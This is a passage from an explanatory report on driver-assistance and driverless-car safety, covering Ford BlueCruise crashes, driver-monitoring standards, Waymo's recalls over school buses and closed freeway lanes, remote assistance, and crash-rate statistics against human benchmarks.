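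In principle, a system could tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road ahead by how far the eyes turn inwards. They turn by about 7 degrees in total to look at something half a metre away, and hardly at all for a distant car. But the system would have to measure each eye separately and very precisely, so it may be easier to place a camera where it can see the phone.

The driver had also received a warning 26 seconds before the crash, and three seconds later the system recorded her eyes as back on the road. The way the system classified a phone makes that record less reassuring.

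### Alcohol, speed and the limits of automatic braking

Better monitoring might not have prevented the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol level was between 0.14 and 0.19 per cent, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit, and cannabis may have impaired her further. Ford had not designed its camera system to detect alcohol or drowsiness. In San Antonio, police found no sign that the Ford's driver was drunk, but the Honda driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level of about 0.3 per cent, which may explain why he had stopped in the middle of a motorway.

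Congress set a deadline of November 2024 for a rule requiring every new car to have technology that detects impaired drivers. NHTSA missed it. The agency's published plan was to finish analysing public comments by November 2026, and it included no date for the rule.

The Ford's driver had less time to respond because of the car's speed. The road in Philadelphia curved, and the Elantra would have been visible from about 160 metres if nothing was in the way. An alert driver needs 61 metres to stop from 45 mph and 129 metres from 72.4 mph. A car ahead of the Ford may have hidden the stopped vehicles for part of that distance. Its driver swerved around them but lost control and hit the barriers.

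Ford offered a form of cruise control that follows speed limits, but drivers could set it to go as much as 20 mph over the limit, and they could use BlueCruise without it. The Philadelphia driver was more than 20 mph over the limit, so she was probably not using this cruise control.

Ford designed its cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it ignored any vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving. At long range, radar can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard for one could cause a rear-end crash. Many drivers would expect the car to brake for a stopped vehicle, and the owner's manual didn't mention that it might not do so above 65 mph. Ford's BlueCruise system allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph.

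Emergency braking is a separate function that also needed strong evidence before acting, a 5 on Ford's confidence scale of 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. The camera and the emergency brake were supposed to back each other up, but both failed in the same few seconds.

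The Mach-E had done well in safety organisations' braking tests, none of which involved approaching a stopped car at more than about 50 mph. A US rule due to apply to most new cars from September 2029 will require them to avoid stopped vehicles at up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must come on but need not slow the car by any set amount. The NTSB calculates that if a car at 74 mph began braking at the distance a car at 62 mph needs to stop, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. Slowing from 74 to 39 mph before impact would cut the chance of a serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent, according to one study of crash data that the NTSB cites.

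### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB cannot impose rules, so it made six recommendations. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make its monitors count repeated short glances, distinguish the road from a phone in front of it, and warn drivers sooner. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on while BlueCruise is in use, since drivers could switch it off, and to set tighter limits on speeding.

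The NTSB similarly recommended that NHTSA require better monitoring in every new Level 2 car. It also wants these cars to record what the automation was doing before a crash and to notify the manufacturer afterwards. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. In the last of its six recommendations, the NTSB asks the Department of Transportation for general guidelines for designing Level 2 systems.

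Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Alcohol is relevant to the Philadelphia crash but does not explain the one in San Antonio. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise.

NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations open at the time. In one, NHTSA is examining four crashes, including these two. That investigation is an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. It covers 129,222 vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes*.

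### Tesla's recall and the investigations that followed

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The agency linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse by drivers, and concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for the freedom it gave drivers.

In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards, as Shepardson notes. The recall was a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering, and suspended access for drivers who repeatedly failed to respond.

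NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the update was adequate. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and drivers had to opt in to part of it and could easily opt out again. The agency had announced no conclusion by late 2025. The NTSB had recommended in 2020 that NHTSA evaluate the system and make sure Tesla corrected any defects, and its March 2026 report still listed that recommendation as open.

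On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into what the car does while the driver supervises it. The investigation followed reports that Teslas had driven through red lights and on the wrong side of the road, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). NHTSA listed 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths, and estimated that about 2.9 million cars had the software. Six of the reports described crashes after a car ran a red light, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication.

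The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, the first step towards a possible recall. It was still at that stage in December, when NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) how the software detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

Tesla requires "a fully attentive driver", according to the NHTSA summary in Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3*. But attention helps little if the driver has no time to react. If her car suddenly pulls away while waiting at a red light, a driver watching the road still needs a second or more to respond.

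NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in fog and other poor visibility is further along. It became an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. Monitoring the driver's eyes would not detect when poor visibility had impaired the car's own sensors.

Crash reports often leave out what the driver was doing. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming car. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla told NHTSA the car's driver assistance was "Verified Engaged", while police had described a driver who lost control. Companies must report a fatal crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so the label does not show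 whether the car was steering at the critical moment or whether the driver was watching.

### Stricter standards in Europe

Cars sold in the United States do not have to monitor the driver, even if they steer themselves. NHTSA's voluntary guidelines recommend designing screens and other devices in cars so that no single glance away from the road needs to last more than two seconds. NHTSA has also researched how to test driver monitors but has not set a standard for them.

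The European Union has required a system that warns distracted drivers in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The requirement applies whether or not the car is steering itself.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. It requires the car to monitor the driver, issue increasingly urgent warnings, and slow to a stop if she doesn't respond. The car must also lock the driver out of the system after prolonged or repeated inattention. The regulation applies in countries that adopt it, including those of the European Union, but the United States has a separate system in which manufacturers certify their own cars.

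The most detailed tests come from the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), an independent body that awards safety ratings. A carmaker can legally sell a car that fails them, but the car is unlikely to get a top rating. The table compares Euro NCAP's protocol for 2026, as the NTSB describes it, with the monitor in the two Fords.

| Behaviour | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol |
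|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No warning | Warning after 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated short looks |
| Looking at a phone held high on the wheel | Counted as watching the road | System must detect phone use |

Under the stricter timings, the second warning in San Antonio would have come at least two seconds earlier, about 10 seconds before impact, when the Honda was some 330 metres away. That might not have prevented the crash, because the driver did not respond to the warning he did receive, which came when the Honda was 267 metres away, nearly twice his stopping distance.

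The rule on repeated glances might have produced another warning in the last five seconds, depending on whether the driver had looked at the road for two full seconds after the previous warning. The records don't fully cover that interval. The Philadelphia case is clearer because a system that could detect the phone would have had a reason to warn the driver.

In the United States, IIHS began rating the safeguards on Level 2 systems in March 2024. Its testers check whether a car can detect a driver who is looking away or holding a phone-like object, how quickly its warnings escalate, and whether it resists attempts to fool its sensors. The ratings also cover lockouts and whether drivers can use the automation with emergency braking switched off. Of the first 14 systems, IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including BlueCruise. The NTSB notes that BlueCruise still compared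 favourably with other companies' systems, which suggests that the general standard was low.

### Whether stricter warnings change behaviour

In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, reminders were effective at keeping drivers' eyes on the road and, where the car required it, their hands on the wheel. But some drivers still hit an obstacle they were looking at, which is the best reason to doubt that a perfect gaze tracker would solve the problem.

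Drivers also adapt to the warnings, as IIHS found in its month-long study of Tesla drivers. In Mueller and colleagues' (2025) study of everyday driving, which the NTSB cites, drivers using a Level 2 system with a wheel sensor got a first warning about their hands every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. Some of them may have been holding the wheel too lightly, but drivers who are warned this often have plainly not learned to avoid the warning.

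A stricter timer should limit the longest looks away, which carry the most risk. In a simulator study of manual driving by Horrey and Wickens (2007), drivers who had looked at an in-car display for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard, and had more collisions. Those who had looked for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. At 70 mph, a car travels about 16 metres in that extra half second.

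With a very low threshold, a driver who checks a side road or looks for a motorcycle behind her may get a warning for driving attentively. If this happens often, she may learn to ignore the chime or stop using the system. A rule that adds up glances over 30 seconds can allow a single careful check while still catching a driver who keeps looking at a screen. A fair trial would give similar drivers stricter and looser versions of the same system for several months and compare how they handled real hazards, as well as how often they looked away.

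Carmakers can also design the steering to keep drivers involved. In research by Fuchs and colleagues (2024), cited by the NTSB, drivers were more engaged when they could share the steering with the car, but the car kept less precisely to the centre of its lane. Shared steering cannot help drivers whose hands are off the wheel, and hands-free driving is the main attraction of systems like BlueCruise.

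### What gaze tracking cannot detect

A camera cannot show whether a driver has understood what she is looking at, and daydreaming may leave few visible signs. Some drivers stare ahead when their minds wander, so a system might check for unusually little eye movement. However, a quiet, straight road can also produce a steady gaze.

Drowsiness is easier to detect, because a camera can measure how long the eyelids stay closed. This takes more than one image. In the picture from San Antonio, for example, the driver's left eye appears closed and the right partly open, which could be sleepiness or a blink.

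Ford had a separate feature that detected drowsiness from irregular steering, so it could not detect a driver who was falling asleep while BlueCruise steered.

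## How a driverless car handles failures without a driver

If mud covers a camera on a driverless car (Level 4), the passenger can keep reading her email, but the car has to detect the blockage, keep control with whatever still works and, if it cannot continue, stop somewhere safe. Engineers must therefore plan for problems that a driver would handle as they arose.

### Sensing, predicting and planning

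Most driverless cars carry several kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. Cameras can read signs and traffic lights but work poorly in glare and darkness. Lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light, so it works at night, but fog and heavy rain scatter the pulses. Radar works well in fog and measures speed directly but produces a coarse picture. Waymo's fifth-generation system has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars with overlapping fields of view, so if mud blocks one camera, other sensors still cover that part of the road.

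Software combines these readings into a list of nearby objects and predicts where each one will go. A planner then compares possible paths, typically by giving each a penalty for the risk of collision, breaking a traffic rule, braking harshly or causing delay. If engineers weight these penalties wrongly, the car can choose a bad path even when it has detected everything correctly.

In spring 2026, Waymo found that on faster roads its cars might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent fix. These changes narrowed the operational design domain to conditions the cars could handle.

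### Backups for brakes, steering and power

The car also has to check itself for faults. It can compare readings from different sensors, test whether the brakes respond as commanded and watch for components that stop sending data. Waymo says its cars have backup braking, steering and power, and a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails.

A backup is most useful if no single fault can disable both it and the main system. Suppose a car has two braking systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both systems fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if 1 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both systems, such as a flaw in shared software, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, a thousand times higher.

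Self-checks work best for detecting broken parts. A dead sensor stops sending data, but software that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may not report an error.

### A formula for the safe following distance

A car with no faults still needs to leave enough room for what other drivers might do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the minimum gap to the car in front:

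d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The values in this table are chosen for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum safe gap | To be calculated |
| v | Speed of the rear car | 31.3 m/s (70 mph) |
| u | Speed of the front car | 31.3 m/s (70 mph) |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest the rear car might accelerate during the response time | 2 m/s² |
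| b | Least braking the rear car will then apply | 5 m/s² |
| B | Hardest the front car might brake | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, 15.9 metres. The third is the rear car's braking distance, 104.3 metres, and the last is the front car's, 61.2 metres. The safe gap is therefore 15.9 + 104.3 − 61.2 = 59 metres, or about 1.9 seconds at 70 mph.

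If the rear car keeps this gap, and brakes at *b* or harder within the response time whenever the gap becomes too small, it cannot run into the car in front. Other rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places where a parked van might hide a pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users followed the rules, they would not collide. A single car that follows them is guaranteed only not to cause a crash, so another road user may still hit it.

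The proof assumes that the car measures positions and speeds correctly and that the chosen limits hold. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops dead, it has braked much harder than 8 metres per second squared. The rear car would then need a gap of 120 metres rather than 59. With the 59-metre gap, it would hit the wreck at about 55 mph while braking at 5 metres per second squared.

More cautious values reduce that danger but make the car harder to use in traffic. With *b* at 4 instead of 5, the gap grows to 85 metres, and on a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into it. The formula also doesn't determine whether the car should be in that lane.

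### What the engineering standards cover

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, such as a brake controller that loses power. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could control it. The highest-rated hazards need the strictest development and testing. A driverless car has no driver to control a hazard, so engineers can't lower a rating by assuming that one would.

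ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such errors and try to reduce both the known dangerous situations and the ones nobody has thought of yet. The unknown situations are much harder to reduce, because engineers cannot prove that their tests include every one.

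UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If a company argues that its cars can safely cross junctions when the traffic lights fail, it must identify the evidence and assumptions behind that claim, including any reliance on remote staff. The standard sets no pass mark for crashes per mile and does not prescribe particular road tests. Its value depends on whether the company looks honestly for gaps in its argument and revises the argument when cars behave unexpectedly.

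### When stopping makes things worse

A driverless car that cannot continue must reach a minimal risk condition, ideally by stopping in a parking space or on a wide hard shoulder. A car that has lost its steering may have to stop in its lane, and one that has lost most of its sensors may have to stop there immediately.

A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024 began with a vehicle stopped in a lane. Stopping on a railway crossing or outside a fire station creates other dangers. But to move somewhere safer, the car must be able to detect what is around it, and a fault or collision may have left it less able to do so.

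In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then part of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. Clearing the lane would have been reasonable after a minor side impact. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to reconstruct the crash, found that the sensors had briefly detected the woman's legs but that the software did not classify or track her. A human driver who had just run someone over would almost certainly have known to keep the car stopped.

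Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so they would stay stopped after a crash like this one. It also failed to tell regulators promptly and fully about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Help from people at a distance

A driverless car can request remote assistance when its software is uncertain what to do. A staff member looks at the car's camera images and gives advice or permission, while the software continues to control the car. For example, the staff member might tell the car whether a road is closed or suggest a route around a parked lorry. Waymo's cars can reject a suggestion that their software assesses as unsafe. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes from a distance.

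Delay makes remote staff unsuitable for emergencies. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that data typically took about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its American centres, and about 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. At the longer delay, sending images to staff and getting a reply back takes half a second. A car at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres in that time, and a person needs further seconds to understand the scene. Remote assistance is therefore much better suited to a car that has already stopped.

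Waymo also disclosed that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half of them worked in the Philippines. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff could drive a car directly at low speed as a last resort. None of the companies he questioned would reveal how often their cars needed help, so it is hard to judge how much they rely on it.

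Staffing for ordinary demand can fall short when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo, but the requests came faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service.

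Requests for help can quickly exceed what remote assistants can handle. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, only about eight assistants are busy. If a power cut made each car ask again after every five minutes of driving, 70 assistants could answer 140 requests a minute, enough to keep only about 700 cars moving. Of the other 300, 70 would be getting an answer and about 230 would be waiting for one.

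Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was smaller. Its fix was to send the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests. This reduces the workload but also removes a human check, so the cars have to be right more often without help.

Remote staff can also give the wrong answer. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for one and sent its staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

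### Waymo and the school buses

In other cases, Waymo's own software caused the error. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and along its other side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off.

Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

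Waymo sent new software to every affected car between 5 and 17 November, before the recall. After the update, the software no longer put clearing the way ahead of the requirement to stay still. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the error.

The violations continued, and Austin's school district had documented 19 by late November and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's Topka (2025). Five incidents happened in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to a letter from the district cited in FOX Business's *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past*. Some of the cars may not yet have received the new software, so those five incidents don't necessarily mean the update failed.

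A violation on 1 December is stronger evidence that the fix was incomplete, since every car had the update by then. According to the district's statement in FOX Business, the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed. The January case in Austin had a different immediate cause. The car stopped correctly but then received bad advice.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier recall had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

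Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and reports it.

### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo has had similar trouble with roadworks on freeways (motorways). Its cars drove past signs closing the entry ramps, then between the cones marking a closed lane.

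| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars enter planned roadworks in Phoenix in six incidents |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway trips with updated software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes in eight more incidents |
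| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the spring incidents happened because the cars either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school bus error because in both cases a usually sensible aim outweighed a more important one.

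The June update helped Waymo's cars recognize roadworks, gave roadworks more weight and made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in them. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and enabled remote staff to do more if a car entered one anyway. A car that enters roadworks at speed is dangerous even if it follows every rule about distance from other vehicles, because workers may be standing behind the cones.

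After the autumn incidents, Waymo changed its software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three of its cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department also cited a car that appeared to try to get past police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

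Waymo describes the circumstances as unusual and says the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall. For now, keeping the cars off freeways removes the danger there, but Waymo can't offer a service it had spent years preparing.

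### Getting in the way of emergency crews

At a fire or a crash, a person in uniform may wave drivers the wrong way down a street or tell them to reverse. Officials told ABC7 San Francisco that driverless cars have driven through crime scenes and obstructed firefighters and paramedics (*New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). A stationary car can be as much of a problem as a moving one, because fire crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off", Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026).

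Waymo's other recall of 19 November 2026 covered cars that could fail to stay stopped for hand signals from people directing traffic, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One car had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, but was in a collision after something briefly blocked the officer from view. A human driver told to wait will normally keep waiting when a van passes in front of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

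A bill before Congress would require a 24-hour hotline between emergency crews and driverless car operators, and would let officials mark an emergency area digitally so that the cars stay out of it. Waymo supports the bill and already follows many of the proposed practices, according to ABC7 San Francisco. A digital boundary would help more at a long-running fire than in the first minutes of an emergency, when crews are still arriving and nobody has had time to draw one.

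### How a fleet's errors differ from one driver's lapse

A tired driver who misses a bus's stop arm doesn't make the next driver more likely to miss it, but every Waymo car with the August 2025 software had the same fault, so two of them facing the same kind of bus could make the same mistake. The errors of the seven cars that entered closed lanes on 18 May were also not independent. The power cut had a similar effect on remote assistance, because cars made thousands of identical decisions to ask for confirmation within a few hours.

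Such an error can be rare per mile and still matter a great deal. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA, so the 12 citations over about seven weeks amount to roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a road test of 100,000 miles would have had about an 8 per cent chance of producing even one violation. If the true number of violations was three times the number of citations, the chance would be only about 23 per cent.

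The risk to a child getting off a school bus depends on how often cars that meet a stopped bus drive past it, which those miles also don't measure. A car could do this alarmingly often even if it almost never crashes. Waymo's good overall crash record therefore does not show whether its cars are safe around school buses or roadworks. A company can test such situations directly, for example by staging hundreds of encounters with school buses on a closed course and in simulation, but only if its engineers have thought of them.

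Shared software also makes errors easier to correct. Waymo updated its fleet in twelve days in November 2025, faster than anyone could retrain every human driver. But the school bus error was introduced by an update, so every release needs testing for new faults. Companies can limit the harm by sending new software to a small part of the fleet first, though a fault that appears once in a million miles may not show up until most of the cars have the new software.

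## What crash records show about automated and human driving

A company's tests can miss a software fault that appears once in a million miles, and deaths are far rarer than that. Showing that an automated car is safer than human drivers therefore requires either driving an enormous distance or counting a more common kind of crash.

### How many miles it takes

By the end of 2015, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had tested its cars for about 1.3 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers.

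Suppose a fleet has a fixed chance *r* of a death in each mile. The chance that it covers *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is very small. To show with confidence *C* that its true rate is no higher than *r*, the fleet has to go far enough for this chance to fall to 1 − *C*:

e^(−rn) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

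Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They used the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing −ln(0.05), or 2.996, by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

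That is the best case, with no deaths. After one death, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and after two, about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed for less severe outcomes and harder questions.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
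| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate is the same as human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That it is safer than human drivers, if it is really 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Researchers can measure the rate of less severe crashes sooner because these crashes happen more often, and precision depends on the number of events. Measuring a rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 events, whether deaths or injuries. At human drivers' rates, a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths but only 125 million to record 96 injuries.

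A large difference also takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered only 7.14 million miles, driven up to October 2023. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Over the miles studied, that is about 3 crashes, compared with the 20 expected of human drivers. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of 3 or fewer crashes would be about 3 in a million.

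Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's record supports this conclusion, because the company gathered most of its evidence while already carrying passengers.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated page of crash data, gives a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the human benchmark of 3.77. Over the whole distance, these rates imply about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023.

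| Area | Rider-only miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

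Waymo's cars also had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, about 3 instead of 58. With so few crashes, chance could have changed the result quite a lot, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 85 per cent to 99 per cent. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90 per cent.

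The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The percentage reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the benchmark.

Waymo's cars have rear-end crashes at about half the human rate, even though these crashes make up a larger share of their total than they do for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crashes across companies, explains that when the rate of one type of crash falls by more than the total, that type makes up a smaller share of the remaining crashes and the other types together make up a larger one.

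Waymo's results have been steady as its fleet has grown. In June, Waymo (2026) reported the same 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes, over 220 million miles to the end of March. But totals that go back to the start of the service can obscure a recent decline in safety. If Waymo's injury-crash rate had doubled in the following three months, when its cars drove about 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82 to 79 per cent.

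### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark estimates how often average drivers would crash if they drove where Waymo's cars do. Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage from the counties it serves. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways.

Next, Waymo weights the records by location. Suppose a city has a quiet district with 2 crashes per million miles and a busy centre with 6. If residents do 80 per cent of their driving in the quiet district, the citywide rate is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 75 per cent of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 5.0, the rate at which an average driver would crash on the same streets.

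Waymo then raises the benchmark by almost half to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 per cent fewer injury crashes. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries, or for crashes in which an airbag deploys, where it reports a reduction of 82 per cent.

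The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault for both Waymo cars and human drivers. If a speeding driver hits a Waymo car waiting at a red light, that crash counts against Waymo, and the human benchmark includes the same kind of crash.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. This treats both groups the same way, but it can omit crashes that a Waymo helped cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an October 2025 crash in which a Waymo stopped in a lane of a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV driver trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The Waymo contributed to that crash, but the comparison excludes it, both because nothing hit the Waymo and because it happened on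 a freeway.

The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night. If its taxis do more night driving than most people, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

The average human crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a careful person might prefer to compare automated vehicles against a tougher standard, sober and attentive drivers. But nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for them.

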